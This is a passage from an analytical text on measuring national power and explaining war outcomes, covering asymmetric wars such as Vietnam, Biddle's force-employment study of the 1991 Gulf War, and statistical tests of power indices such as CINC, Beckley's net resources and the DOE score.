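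This inequality affects politics at home. In a war for survival, military needs come first, but in a limited war the generals have to compete for money with schools and hospitals, and people ask why they should pay higher taxes or send their sons. Mack points out that the British public raised little moral objection to the bombing of Dresden, while the bombing of Vietnamese villages caused widespread protest in the United States. He attributes the difference to what each public thought was at stake, rather than to Americans being kinder people. The American army had fought well in the Second World War, but in the last years in Vietnam it suffered desertions and mutinies, and some soldiers murdered officers who sent them on dangerous patrols.

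The insurgents therefore had to avoid defeat while making the war steadily more expensive. Henry Kissinger wrote in 1969 that "the guerrilla wins if he does not lose." Only 3 percent of the French forces in Indochina fought at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, but their defeat ended the French government's ability to continue the war. Tet had a similar effect in the United States, despite the communists' losses. Johnson decided not to run for another term, and the government refused a request for more troops for the first time, turning down another 200,000.

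Military strength could even be counterproductive in such a war. Each increase in troops raised the burden on the public at home, and with it the opposition to the war. In Algeria, harsh repression also turned much of the population against the French, which the rebels had failed to do by themselves. General Jacques Massu's soldiers used torture to destroy the rebels' network in Algiers, and news of the torture strengthened the opposition in France. Baldwin's point about liabilities applies here, because the people the army has to influence include voters at home.

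Mack's argument also avoids Baldwin's complaint about excuses. If resolve depends on whether a state's survival is at stake, an analyst can estimate it before the war begins instead of inferring it from the outcome. Critics of the war were often told that democracy was to blame for the defeat, since dictatorships can silence opponents. Mack argued that members of a ruling elite also quarrel over the cost of a limited war, though he conceded that the Soviet Union had crushed resistance in Hungary and Czechoslovakia and that Portugal, then a dictatorship, had not yet lost its African wars. In the spring of 1974, shortly after he finished the article, Portuguese officers overthrew their government, and Portugal soon gave up its African colonies.

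Still, Mack drew most of his evidence from wars that the stronger side lost. In 1956 the stakes were just as unequal, because Hungary could not invade the Soviet Union either, yet Soviet troops won in days. Unequal stakes are therefore not enough to cause this kind of defeat, though they may be necessary for it.

### Strategy and the wrong kind of army

Arreguín-Toft looked at strong states' victories as well as their defeats. He measured a side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He halved the result for the stronger side, because that side usually has commitments elsewhere, and called a war asymmetric if the stronger side still had at least five times the other's power. Suppose one state has 50 million people and 500,000 soldiers, and its opponent has 10 million people and 200,000 soldiers. The first has 12.5 times its opponent's power before halving and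 6.25 times after, so a war between them would count as asymmetric.

Among roughly 200 such wars between 1800 and 1998, the weaker side won nearly 30 percent, a large share for wars this unequal. That share rose over time, with the largest shift after 1950. But the stronger side still won about seven in ten, so even a crude count of people and soldiers predicted the winner much better than chance. Multiplying the two counts also makes some contests look more one-sided than they were. In the example, the stronger state has only two and a half times as many soldiers.

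Arreguín-Toft had three objections to Mack's theory. First, strong states often behave as if their survival were at stake when it isn't. American leaders feared that losing South Vietnam would discredit the United States as leader of the free world and that other countries would then fall to communism, so they fought with more determination than the theory implies. Second, the theory doesn't explain why some unequal wars end quickly, before anyone grows weary of them. Third, if a gap in power produces a gap in resolve, weak states should win about equally often in any period with the same gap in power, but they don't.

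His own explanation was that the outcome depends on how the two sides' strategies interact. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's ability to fight, usually by defeating its army. An indirect strategy aims to destroy the enemy's will to fight, and includes guerrilla warfare by the weak and attacks on civilians by the strong. When both sides use the same approach, the weaker side has no protection from the other's superior resources. When they use opposite approaches, the weaker side can avoid the worst attacks and prolong the war until the stronger side's public or leaders lose patience. In his data, the stronger side won 76 percent of wars with matching approaches, and the weaker side won 63 percent of wars with opposite approaches.

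These figures support Baldwin over a simple count of resources, since the same advantage had very different effects in different kinds of war. Arreguín-Toft also explains why a strong state cannot just change its strategy: its troops, equipment and training are "not fungible". The United States had built much of its army to fight the Soviet Union in Europe, the war it feared most, and then had to use that army to look for guerrillas in the jungle. However, a side's strategy is hard to classify, because researchers usually know how the war ended and states often change strategy partway through. In 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks and regular divisions, and South Vietnamese troops stopped them with heavy American air support. Another conventional invasion succeeded in 1975, after the American aircraft had left. Both results fit Arreguín-Toft's rule that resources count most when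 the two sides fight in the same way. They also mean that Hanoi did not win the war through guerrilla warfare alone.

Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson, in *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), blamed modern defeats by insurgents on armies' dependence on vehicles. Nineteenth-century soldiers on campaign lived among the local population and often took food from it, so they got to know the people there. Troops who travel in armoured vehicles and receive supplies from distant bases learn much less, so they find it harder to distinguish insurgents from other people and to reward or punish the right ones. Their mistakes create new enemies. Lyall and Wilson tested this on 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005, measuring mechanization by the number of soldiers per vehicle. More mechanized armies were more likely to lose. So were foreign occupiers and governments whose opponents received outside support,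 and the United States in Vietnam fit both descriptions. Rough terrain made no clear difference, although jungle is often blamed for such defeats.

Lyall and Wilson also compared two American divisions in Iraq in 2003 and 2004, one of which relied much more heavily on vehicles. The less mechanized division did better at gathering information and using force selectively. The comparison holds the country and the enemy fairly constant, although the divisions had different commanders. It is harder to isolate the effect of vehicles across two centuries, because nationalism and modern weapons spread to insurgents over much the same period as armies mechanized. But if Lyall and Wilson are even partly right, an index that raises an army's score for every vehicle counts a disadvantage as an advantage in this kind of war.

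### Measuring how well a government uses its resources

Baldwin distrusted the conversion explanation because analysts usually invoked it only after a defeat. Organski and Kugler (1977), in *Estimating Outcomes and Consequences of Interstate Wars*, tried to measure an important part of conversion independently. They reasoned that a capable government can get resources from its society, and that taxation shows how well it does so.

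A simple comparison of tax revenues would be unfair, because an oil company is easier to tax than a peasant who eats what he grows. A regression was therefore used to estimate how much tax each country could be expected to collect, given the shares of exports, agriculture and mining in its economy. A country's *tax effort* was the tax it actually collected divided by this estimate. A score above 1 meant that a government collected more than expected for its economy. North Vietnam scored far above 1. Saudi Arabia might score badly despite its large revenue, because most of the money came from oil.

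They then calculated power as

Power = GNP × (tax effort)^1.75 + foreign aid × tax effort

where GNP is gross national product and foreign aid includes the cost of military operations by allies. Tax effort multiplies aid too, on the assumption that a government that wastes its own resources will waste other people's.

This can reverse a ranking. Suppose, using invented figures, that the North has a GNP of $2 billion, a tax effort of 2 and $0.5 billion in aid, while the South has a GNP of $3 billion, a tax effort of 0.8 and no aid. The South has the larger economy, but the North's power is 7.7 and the South's is only 2.0. If the United States then spends $7 billion on the South's behalf, the South's power rises to 7.6, about equal to the North's.

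By GNP alone, South Vietnam was stronger than the North throughout the war. By Organski and Kugler's new measure, the North was much stronger until the United States intervened in force. The two sides were then roughly equal at the peak of the American effort, and the South fell far behind again as the Americans left. Organski and Kugler thought these estimates fit the course of the war well, from communist advance to stalemate to the South's defeat. They rejected explanations based on will, generalship, terrain or guerrilla tactics, and attributed the result to North Vietnam's political organization.

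Organski and Kugler's measure also improved on older ones in other wars. Before the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, Egypt had 73 percent of the two countries' combined power according to the index that became CINC, and 61 percent according to GNP. The new measure put Israel level with its Arab opponents in 1967 and well ahead in 1973. This helped explain why Israel won both wars, but not why it won quickly in 1967 and struggled at first in 1973. They guessed that the side that attacked first had gained a large advantage, which no measure of tax collection would detect.

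There are stronger reasons for caution. The researchers deliberately chose wars whose outcomes older measures would have predicted wrongly, so any measure that favoured well-organized governments had a good chance of looking better. They also had no separate data on how well governments spent what they collected, and raised tax effort to the power of 1.75 as a compromise. With an exponent of 1, the invented figures would put the South ahead, 8 to 5. The calculation also multiplies American military spending by South Vietnam's tax effort, even though American forces ran their own operations. If the $7 billion counted in full, the South would score 9.0 and lead the North.

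Even so, the study weakens Baldwin's objection to the conversion explanation. Tax records exist before a war starts, so an analyst can use them to estimate in advance how well a government will mobilize its resources, rather than make excuses afterwards. In 1965, officials in Washington could have used these records to see that South Vietnam was weaker than its economy suggested, but not to predict how much the United States would spend there or how many years Americans would put up with the war.

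## The Gulf War of 1991 and the use of forces in battle

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United States assembled a coalition to drive the Iraqi army out. Congress debated whether to approve a war, focusing largely on how many Americans would be killed or wounded. Scholars, government analysts and generals estimated casualties using computer models, past wars and professional judgement, and almost all their estimates were far too high. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), the military analyst Stephen Biddle compared the published forecasts with the actual casualties. The closest forecast was more than twice the true figure, the next was six times too high, and most were over ten times too high. Some official projections were reportedly off by a factor of more than 200.

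The Coalition sent 795,000 troops, 540,000 of them American, and lost 240, or fewer than one in 3,000. Its loss rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in the Six-Day War of 1967, a victory that some forecasters had used as their model of a one-sided campaign.

Predicting the winner was much easier, because the United States alone had far more than Iraq of almost everything the Composite Index counts. But comparing resources was no use for predicting how heavy the winner's losses would be. That matters for a measure of power, because an actor that expects heavy losses may not try at all. The Senate approved the war by only 52 votes to 47. If a few more senators had believed the forecasts of heavy losses, the United States could have had a great deal of potential power over Iraq but very little probable power.

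### Why weapons, numbers and morale do not explain the result

The war began with nearly six weeks of bombing. Iraq had 26 divisions of conscript infantry in a defensive belt near the Saudi border, nine better army divisions behind them, and eight divisions of the Republican Guard, its elite force, further back. On 24 February 1991 American Marines attacked the belt near the coast while two army corps swept round its western end. The conscripts surrendered in large numbers, but the Guard fought when the American VII Corps reached it on 26 February. In about 41 hours of battle, VII Corps destroyed as many as 1,350 Iraqi tanks, while losing 47 soldiers and no more than 36 armoured vehicles of all kinds to enemy fire.

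Most analysts credited the Coalition's technology. They thought that aircraft with precision weapons had wrecked the Iraqi army before the ground war started, or that the American M1A1 tank had outclassed Iraq's Soviet-designed T-72s. Others credited the Coalition's numbers, or thought the Iraqis had been too demoralized to fight.

Biddle tested these explanations by comparing different parts of the war. The bombing destroyed about 48 percent of Iraq's tanks in the area but less than 24 percent of the Guard's. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived. At least 600 of them, with another 600 armoured vehicles, belonged to units known to have fought back. The whole German army in Normandy had fewer than 500 tanks in July 1944. If those 1,200 Iraqi vehicles had done as well as Arab tanks did against Israel in 1967, they would have destroyed about 160 Coalition armoured vehicles instead of about 40.

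The M1A1 had a bigger gun and better armour than older tanks, as well as *thermal sights*, which detect heat and so work at night and through dust. But the two Marine divisions, which used mostly M60A1 tanks from the 1960s with none of these advantages, lost fewer tanks than the Army. Better tanks don't guarantee victory in exercises either. At the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, American units with M1A1s almost always lose mock battles against a resident American force that simulates a T-72 unit.

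Superior numbers don't explain the Coalition's low losses either. The Coalition had more troops in the region, but it won some of its most one-sided victories where it did not outnumber the Iraqis locally. At Medina Ridge, an American brigade made a frontal attack on a Republican Guard brigade of about the same size in a prepared position, which usually brings the attacker heavy losses. The American brigade destroyed the Iraqi armour in 40 minutes without losing a soldier.

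Poor Iraqi skill is the most plausible of the usual explanations, and Biddle accepts it as part of the answer. But he argues that other armies have been just as badly outclassed. British troops were far more skilled than the Italians they fought in North Africa in 1941, and the Royal Marines were far more skilled than the Argentine conscripts they fought in 1982, yet both British forces lost soldiers at more than ten times the Coalition's rate. Skill is hard to compare across wars, so the argument isn't conclusive. But anyone who attributes the Coalition's low losses to skill alone has to argue that the skill gap in 1991 was by far the largest of the century.

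### Force employment and the modern system

Analysts usually forecast wars by counting weapons and rating their quality. In the review *Transformation*, Owens (2006) repeats a story about this habit from Harry Summers, who wrote a well-known book on Vietnam. In the story, Pentagon analysts in 1969 fed all the available figures on the United States and North Vietnam into a computer to calculate when the United States would win, and the result was that it had already won in 1964.

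Owens was reviewing *Military Power* (2004), in which Biddle developed his account of the Gulf War into a general theory. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016), the book sorts existing explanations of victory into numerical superiority, technological superiority and force employment, and finds that all of them rest on weak evidence. Biddle's own theory treats force employment, meaning an army's doctrine and tactics in the field, as the most important factor.

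The theory starts from the observation that by 1914 machine guns and artillery had made it close to suicidal for large bodies of troops to move in the open. Later weapons can kill exposed troops at longer range. But an army still has to move to take ground, so it needs ways of moving that offer the enemy few targets.

By 1918 the armies of the First World War had developed methods for surviving and advancing under heavy fire, which Biddle calls the *modern system*. Soldiers use *cover*, which stops bullets, and *concealment*, which keeps the enemy from seeing them. They spread out (*dispersion*), so that one shell can't kill many of them. Some fire at the enemy to make it hard to shoot back (*suppression*) while others advance, and small groups choose their own routes instead of moving in long lines. Infantry, tanks and artillery work together (*combined arms*), because each can deal with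 threats that would destroy the others. On a larger scale, a defender arranges troops in *depth*, so that an attacker who breaks through one position runs into another, and holds back *reserves* to send wherever the main attack comes. An attacker gathers forces on a short stretch of front and leaves the rest thinly held.

An army that does all this well exposes few targets, even to very good weapons, whereas the mistakes of an unskilled army lead to heavier losses as weapons improve. Better technology therefore widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies, while a war between two skilled armies may turn out much as it would have decades earlier. Similarly, extra troops only help if they live long enough to fight.

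The methods are well known, but many states can't or won't adopt them. They require long training and junior leaders who make their own decisions, and a dictator who fears a coup may not want such leaders. Defending in depth can also mean abandoning towns near the border. Two states with equal populations, budgets and arsenals may therefore have very different armies.

### The Battle of 73 Easting

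The best evidence for the theory comes from the Battle of 73 Easting, fought on 26 February 1991 and named after a north–south line on American maps. Late that afternoon, in a sandstorm, three companies of the 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment ran into a brigade of the Republican Guard's Tawakalna division. The Americans had orders to find the Iraqi defences and hold them in place for heavier units coming up behind, but they attacked at once. One company, with nine M1 tanks and twelve Bradleys, which have lighter armour, hit 37 T-72s and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. The three companies had 68 armoured vehicles between them and destroyed 113 Iraqi ones. Iraqi fire destroyed one Bradley and killed one American. American fire probably destroyed a second American vehicle.

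The Iraqis had not given up. They kept shooting as American tanks passed within a few hundred metres, some fired rockets at the tanks from behind, and they counterattacked after dark. They suffered about 600 casualties.

But the Guard had made serious mistakes. Western armies dig their tanks into the ground and hide the soil they dig out. The Guard had piled sand around its vehicles, which offered no protection and made their positions visible from thousands of metres away across the flat desert. American crews saw tank rounds go through the sand, through the vehicle behind it, and keep going.

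The Guard also failed to warn its main position of the attack. It had placed a few observation posts in front, and a one-word radio message from any of them would have been enough. Commanders could also have agreed to treat a missed radio call as an alarm. The Americans evidently destroyed the posts before anyone there sent a message, and nobody in the main position realized that the silence meant an attack. One captured lieutenant recalled that he first knew of the attack when the turret of the next tank blew off.

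The surprise did so much damage because of the bombing that came before it. Aircraft had destroyed relatively few of the Guard's tanks, but weeks of air attack had taught Iraqi crews that their vehicles were targets. Many stayed out of them and ran to shelters when they heard explosions, and some did this when the American tanks opened fire. In one part of the battlefield, 18 minutes passed before the Americans saw any return fire.

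American skill mattered too. The regiment kept a tight formation through a long advance in the storm, and 85 percent of its shots hit.

### Changing skill and technology in simulations

After the war, the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research centre, and the US Army reconstructed the battle from interviews, documents and surveys of the ground. Researchers could then simulate it on a computer with some conditions changed. Biddle varied two Iraqi mistakes, the exposed positions and the lack of warning, and two American advantages, thermal sights and control of the air. In the simulations, control of the air mattered mainly because it kept Iraqi crews out of their vehicles.

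| Thermal sights | Control of the air | Iraqi positions | Iraqi warning | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Exposed | No | 2 |
| Yes | Yes | Exposed | Yes | About 2 |
| Yes | Yes | Dug in | No | 5 |
| Yes | Yes | Dug in | Yes | Almost 50 |
| No | Yes | Exposed | No | 16 |
| No | Yes | Exposed | Yes | 39 |
| No | No | Exposed | No | 40 |

The first row reproduces the real battle, with an average loss of two American vehicles, close to the actual loss of one to Iraqi fire. When the Iraqis corrected both mistakes, the same American force with the same weapons lost more than 70 percent of its vehicles, and Iraqi losses fell from 86 to about 30.

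Thermal sights gave the Americans an advantage of more than 1,600 metres in the sandstorm. A properly dug position removes this advantage. The whole tank sits below ground level while its commander looks out of the hatch, and it drives up a ramp to fire only when he sees a target. The attackers therefore can't see the tank until they are close enough for the defenders to see them too.

Correcting one mistake hardly helped the Iraqis as long as the Americans had all their technology, because either mistake alone let the Americans win the battle with few losses.

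Four of the runs show most clearly how skill and technology interact. In all four, the Iraqi positions are exposed and the Americans control the air.

| American vehicles lost | Iraqis have no warning | Iraqis have warning |
|---|---|---|
| **With thermal sights** | 2 | About 2 |
| **Without thermal sights** | 16 | 39 |

The effects of warning and thermal sights cannot simply be added together, because each depends on the other. When the Americans have thermal sights, Iraqi warning makes almost no difference to American losses. Without the sights, warning raises those losses from about 16 vehicles to 39. The sights therefore reduce losses by 14 vehicles when the Iraqis have no warning and by about 37 when they do, so no single figure can express what the sights are worth, even in this one battle.

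Taking away control of the air as well as the sights raises losses from 16 to 40, almost the same as giving the Iraqis warning. This is probably because in both cases the Iraqi crews are in their vehicles when the shooting starts.

Another run changed only the Americans' skill. They kept their technology and the Iraqis still made both mistakes, but the American regiment arrived strung out in small groups, as a poorly trained unit might after a long march. The regiment lost more than 25 vehicles.

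These results do not show that skill matters more than technology, because removing the two American advantages while keeping the Iraqi mistakes multiplied American losses by 20, nearly as large an effect as correcting the mistakes. They also do not show that Iraq could have saved itself just by digging better positions and using its radios. The simulation gives every crew American standards of gunnery and coordination by default, so the Iraqis who inflict almost 50 losses are fighting with that level of skill. The real Guard would have needed years of reform to reach it.

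The Army ran its own simulations of a better Iraqi defence and found much smaller American losses, which is the most awkward result for Biddle's argument. Biddle explains that the Army assumed shallower positions, which left the turrets exposed, so it corrected the Iraqi mistake only in part. This explanation fits his argument that partial improvement achieves little, but it also means that the most dramatic figure depends on the exact depth of the positions.

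### Whether skill or technology would have been enough

Daryl Press, another specialist in military affairs, argued that either superior skill or superior technology alone would have produced the result. As evidence for skill, he cited the fighting at the Burqan oil field, where Marines with older equipment defeated an Iraqi counterattack without loss. For technology, he cited Wadi al Batin, where Iraqi tanks fired from very short range and still failed to stop the M1A1s.

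Biddle replied in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997) that the Marines at Burqan were mostly defending, and skilled defenders have often beaten off clumsy attacks with few losses of their own. The rest of the ground war consisted largely of attacks on prepared positions, which normally bring the attacker heavy losses. At Wadi al Batin, at least 76 T-72s, firing from stationary positions at exposed targets, scored between four and eleven hits, so the battle is weak evidence of what a skilled defence could have done. Four M1A1s were destroyed there by shots through their thinner side and rear armour, so the tank was not invulnerable. The Iraqis didn't try to get such shots at the side of advancing tanks, as American commanders train to do.

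The cases support Biddle's argument better than Press's. But as Biddle points out, they were explaining different things. Press wanted to know why the Coalition won so easily, and Biddle why it lost ten times fewer soldiers than even the most successful earlier attackers. Press's question is more relevant to anyone interested mainly in achieved control. The Coalition wanted the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, and it would very probably have succeeded with worse tanks or less skilful crews. Israel, for example, had won in 1967 without thermal sights. The combination of skill and technology explains how many soldiers an attacker loses in gaining control better than it explains whether the attacker gains control.

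In two other critiques, Thomas Keaney gave most weight to air power, while Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts stressed the Coalition's better knowledge of where both sides' forces were. Both factors fit within Biddle's account more easily than they count against it. Much of air power's effect came from driving Iraqi crews out of their tanks, and better information is most useful against an enemy who hasn't hidden.

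### Operation Michael and Operation Goodwood

One desert war is a narrow basis for a general theory, so Biddle's book also examines two battles from the world wars. Owens notes that both battles seemed to favour the rival explanations, which makes them harder tests of Biddle's theory.

In Operation Michael, the offensive Germany launched on 21 March 1918, the Germans broke through the British lines and advanced about 40 miles. An analyst going by weapons and numbers would have predicted another stalemate, because the Western Front had been deadlocked for more than three years, the two sides were fairly evenly matched along its whole length, and the Germans had almost no tanks. But the Germans attacked with a short, intense bombardment and small groups of infantry that slipped past strongpoints, while the British had crowded too many of their troops near the front and kept too few in reserve.

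In Operation Goodwood, on 18 July 1944, a British attack near Caen, in Normandy, stopped after a few miles, although a comparison of resources would have predicted success. Three British armoured divisions attacked after about 2,000 bombers had struck the German defences. The Germans were heavily outnumbered and had lost control of the air, but they had built a defence several miles deep, with guns hidden in villages and reserves behind. The British tanks crossed open ground in dense columns and got ahead of their infantry and artillery. By Biddle's count, a German force with 230 tanks destroyed 500 British tanks.

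Together the two battles are good evidence that neither modern weapons nor large numbers are enough to break through a defence, and that attackers can sometimes do so without either. They are weaker evidence for the modern system in particular, because a historian who already knows that the British line broke is more likely to judge that it was badly arranged.

Germany couldn't replace the roughly 250,000 casualties it suffered in Michael, while American troops were arriving in France by the hundred thousand, and by November it had lost the war. The British replaced the tanks they lost at Goodwood within weeks. Their attack had also helped keep German armour near Caen, and the Americans broke out further west a week later. In both cases the side with more resources won the war despite losing the battle, which fits Mearsheimer's argument about long wars of attrition.

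### Evidence from larger numbers of battles

The *Journal of Strategic Studies* held a roundtable on *Military Power* in 2005. Horowitz and Rosen (2005), in *Evolution or Revolution?*, called the book a major contribution, partly because political scientists build theories on power but often make little effort to understand where it comes from. Biddle had made the stronger claim that the standard measures of capability predict military outcomes no better than coin flips.

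In *What Determines Military Victory?*, Ryan Grauer and Michael Horowitz (2012) tested the theory on a larger set of battles. They recorded each battle only as won or lost, and they selected decisive battles already knowing how each war had ended. Biddle's most striking claim is about losses, which a record of wins and defeats doesn't measure. Military analysts often use the *loss-exchange ratio* instead, which is a side's casualties divided by the casualties it inflicts. The American ratio in the Gulf War was below 0.03, while the Soviet ratio in the war against Finland in 1939–40 was above 5. Both wars count as victories, although Soviet losses were so heavy that they helped persuade Hitler that the Red Army was weak.

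Other evidence favours counting forces. *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (2013) compared wealth, democracy and relative military capability as predictors of who wins wars between states, and found military capability the strongest and most consistent of the three. This makes it hard to argue that numbers are nearly irrelevant, but it doesn't refute Biddle, since large armies can win wars with terrible losses and the study did not compare capability with force employment.

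Biddle granted that weapons developed after 1991 could bring about the revolution in warfare that the weapons of 1991 had not. After more than three years of full-scale fighting in Ukraine, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, wrote in its *Introduction* (2025) to a report on recent wars that military change is sometimes gradual and sometimes sudden.

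### Skill as a resource or as conversion

Most writers would treat an army's skill as part of converting resources into actual power. Baldwin included skill in potential power and preferred to treat it as another power resource.

Baldwin's view has much in its favor. A state can build skill by spending money and time on training, keep it for years, and lose it through neglect. It can also measure skill, at least roughly, without fighting a war. The mock battles in the Mojave compare how well units use their equipment, with results that a list of the equipment would not predict. Governments treat skill as something to buy when they divide a budget between training and new weapons. Biddle advised the United States not to pay for faster modernization by cutting training. The military budget entered in the Composite Index is the same size whether the government spends the money on training or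 on weapons.

But skill can't be added to an index as a seventh component alongside steel and soldiers. In an average, an extra unit of one component adds the same amount regardless of the others, whereas in the simulations each factor's effect depended on the others. A single multiplier, like the one Cline used for strategy and will, would not work either. Warning the Iraqis barely changed American losses when the attackers had thermal sights, but multiplied them by 2.4 when they did not. Digging in multiplied losses by 2.5 without warning and by about 25 with it. An analyst would need a different multiplier for each combination of weapons and mistakes.

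The effect of skill also depends on the opponent. The American regiment's advantage came partly from Iraqi mistakes, and its equally well-trained crews would have been much less effective against an enemy who had dug in and posted a reliable lookout. This supports Baldwin's larger point better than his classification of skill does. An analyst can list an army's training among its resources, but the effect of that training depends on both armies.

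Estimating skill beforehand is possible but difficult. Iraq's war with Iran from 1980 to 1988 gave evidence of how its army fought, and many people in 1990 concluded from it that the Iraqis were battle-hardened. They were experienced, but mostly at fighting an army that also had serious weaknesses. Biddle complained that governments had worked for more than thirty years to improve their estimates of how weapons perform, but had spent almost nothing on studying how well national armies use them.

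He also limited his theory to the control of territory in medium- to high-intensity land war. He measures success by the losses each side suffers and inflicts, the ground it gains or holds, and how long this takes. Armies also keep the peace, enforce sanctions, hunt terrorists and fight guerrillas, and an army that is good at one of these tasks may be poor at another. His limits amount to a broad policy-contingency framework, though he does not use that term. Within this framework, the American army of 1991 was extraordinarily powerful against Iraqi tanks in the open desert, but the theory cannot be used to estimate how well that army would have governed an Iraqi city.

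## Statistical tests of power indices on past wars and disputes

Vietnam and the Gulf War are only two cases, and there are many others in which the side with more resources won. A fairer test of an index is how often the side with the higher score wins. Biddle gives the most pessimistic answer, that the standard measures of capability predict the winner no better than a coin flip. Researchers use these measures to study arms races, alliances, deterrence and the causes of war, so if he is right, many of their findings are in doubt.

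This claim is based partly on the fact that the side with fewer resources has won about half of all modern wars. Biddle also looked at individual battles and campaigns. Several counts of troops and material did not predict the ratio of casualties, and the results for ground gained were mixed.

Michael Beckley, who objected to calling North Vietnam the greater power, thought the casualty test was unfair. Casualty ratios measure how good an army is soldier for soldier, whereas most indices measure the resources a state has, and large, poor states often make up for bad troops with more of them. Russia, for example, sent many soldiers into battle without rifles in both world wars. But Biddle did not rely on victory alone because a weak but determined state can win a war against a strong one that cares less.

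### Net resources

Beckley agreed that the usual measures were poor, but thought the main problem was that they counted gross resources. In *The Power of Nations* (2018), an article with the same title as Knorr's book, he compared these measures with *net resources*, which are what a country has left after paying three kinds of cost. Production costs include the raw materials used to make things and the damage done by pollution. Welfare costs cover food, health care and schooling. Security costs cover policing and protecting the population, including soldiers needed at home to keep order. A country with a billion poor people may produce a lot and still have little to spare for a war or a foreign loan.

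Nobody has kept full records of these costs for two centuries, so Beckley used a proxy:

Net resources ≈ GDP × GDP per head = GDP² / population

GDP stands for the size of the economy, and GDP per head stands for how efficiently the country produces and how much it is likely to have left over. The score halves if the population doubles while output stays the same, and quadruples if output doubles while the population stays the same.

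Germany and Russia before the First World War show the difference this makes. The figures below are the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates for 1913, in 1990 dollars. The Russian figures cover the territory that later became the Soviet Union.

| | GDP ($ billion) | Population (million) | GDP per head ($) | GDP × GDP per head (Germany = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 237 | 65 | 3,648 | 100 |
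| Russia | 232 | 156 | 1,488 | 40 |

Germany and Russia had equal GDPs, and Russia had far more people to recruit, but Germany was two and a half times as strong by Beckley's measure of net resources. Germany kept most of its army in France during the First World War and still beat Russia, which gave up Poland, Ukraine and the Baltic provinces in March 1918. This case supports Beckley's measure, although Russia was also fighting Austria-Hungary and the Ottoman Empire, and had been through two revolutions by the time it made peace.

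Beckley's formula multiplies rather than subtracts, and this choice affects the results. *The Balance of Power and War* describes an alternative called surplus domestic product, proposed by Anders, Fariss and Markowitz in 2020, which is GDP minus the minimum needed to keep everyone alive. If that minimum was $400 a head in 1913, Germany had $211 billion left and Russia $170 billion, a German lead of only 24 percent. To reach Beckley's ratio of 2.5 by subtraction, the deduction would have to be nearly $1,060 a head, or 71 percent of the average Russian income. Total costs may well have been that high, since Beckley includes much more than food, but his formula assumes this without measuring it.

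The two methods also give different results for rich countries. Suppose two states have the same GDP, but GDP per person is $40,000 in one and $80,000 in the other. Deducting $1,000 per person leaves them almost equal, but Beckley's formula rates the second as twice as strong.

### Beckley's tests on wars and disputes

Beckley checked how often the side with the higher score had won, using 54 wars with one state on each side and 276 lesser disputes.

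| Measure | Winners picked in 54 wars | Winners picked in 276 disputes |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 68% | 64% |
| CINC | 70% | 64% |
| GDP × GDP per head | 78% | 70% |

The coin-flip claim is wrong on these figures, at least about who wins. CINC correctly predicted the winner in about 38 of the 54 wars, and coin flips would do at least that well only about once in 500 tries. That success rate is close to Arreguín-Toft's finding that the stronger side won about seven in ten very unequal wars.

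The evidence that net resources predict better than CINC is much weaker. A lead of eight percentage points across 54 wars is only about four wars. The two measures must predict the same winner in most cases, so only the wars in which they disagree can separate them. Suppose they disagreed in twelve and Beckley's measure was right in eight. If neither measure were better, chance would still produce a lead at least that large about one time in five. Even if they disagreed in just four wars and his measure was right every time, the probability would be one in sixteen. Reclassifying two or three of the results could remove most of the lead.

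The six-point gap in the disputes comes to about 17 cases, which is better evidence. If the measures disagreed in 61 disputes and Beckley's was right in 39 of them, chance alone would produce a lead that large only about 2 percent of the time. But that calculation treats each dispute as independent, and the same rivals often have repeated disputes, so ranking one pair correctly can count as several successes.

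Beckley also repeated 24 published studies with his measure in place of the standard one, and the statistical models fitted the data better in most of them. This shows that the measure is useful to researchers, but not necessarily that it measures power better. It includes income per head, which is correlated with democracy, trade and much else that affects how states behave, so it could improve a model for reasons unrelated to net resources.

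### The Dispute Outcome Expectations score

Robert Carroll and Brenton Kenkel, in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (2019), kept the six resources in CINC but combined them differently. They wanted to replace the *capability ratio*, which is one state's CINC score divided by the sum of both states' scores. In 2007 the United States had a score of 0.142 and China 0.199, so the American ratio relative to China was 0.142 / 0.341, or about 0.42. They concluded that the capability ratio is "barely better than random guessing" at predicting how disputes end.

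Carroll and Kenkel's replacement for CINC, the Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score, gives the probabilities, for a particular pair of states, that the first would win a dispute between them, that the second would, and that neither would. To produce it, they trained computer models on past militarized disputes, in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. They gave the models each state's six components separately, along with how each dispute ended. Where a component was missing, they filled the gap with several plausible values and trained models on each version of the data, whereas CINC averages the components that remain.

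They used an *ensemble*, which combines the predictions of several kinds of model and gives more weight to those that predict well. Unlike CINC, such models can give the six components unequal weights. The models can also detect when the value of one resource depends on another, for example if extra soldiers help only a state that can equip them.

A flexible model can easily fit chance patterns in its training data that don't hold in other cases, so researchers test it *out of sample*, on cases they left out when training it. Carroll and Kenkel found that the DOE score performed an order of magnitude better on such tests than the capability ratio.

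Because both measures use the same six resources, much of CINC's poor record must come from its formula, which is a strong argument for counting resources. Still, the improvement may be modest, since it is ten times a very small one, and the models include no data on training, tactics or what the two governments want. The DOE score is calculated for a pair of states, as a relational measure should be, but it would be the same whether they were disputing a border or fishing.

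Carroll and Kenkel also put their score into 18 earlier studies that had included power only as a background factor, on subjects as different as river treaties, refugees and the laws of war. It usually improved the fit, both on the original data and out of sample, which is a harder test than the one used in Beckley's replications. In a nineteenth study, which was mainly about power, the new measure changed the conclusion. That study, published by William Reed and three colleagues in 2008, examined how the chance of conflict depends on the distribution of power and of benefits between two states. With DOE scores, conflict was always most likely when the state with fewer benefits had most of the power, which contradicts the original conclusion. *The Balance of Power and War* points out that the common indices are closely correlated, but it still isn't always safe to substitute one for another.

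### Why 70 percent can be barely better than guessing

Beckley's 64 to 70 percent for CINC appears to conflict with Carroll and Kenkel's assessment of a ratio built from the same scores, mostly because the two studies treated stalemates differently. Beckley measured how often the index correctly predicted the winner, which is only possible for contests that somebody won. Most militarized disputes end with neither side giving way, and Carroll and Kenkel's models had to predict those outcomes too.

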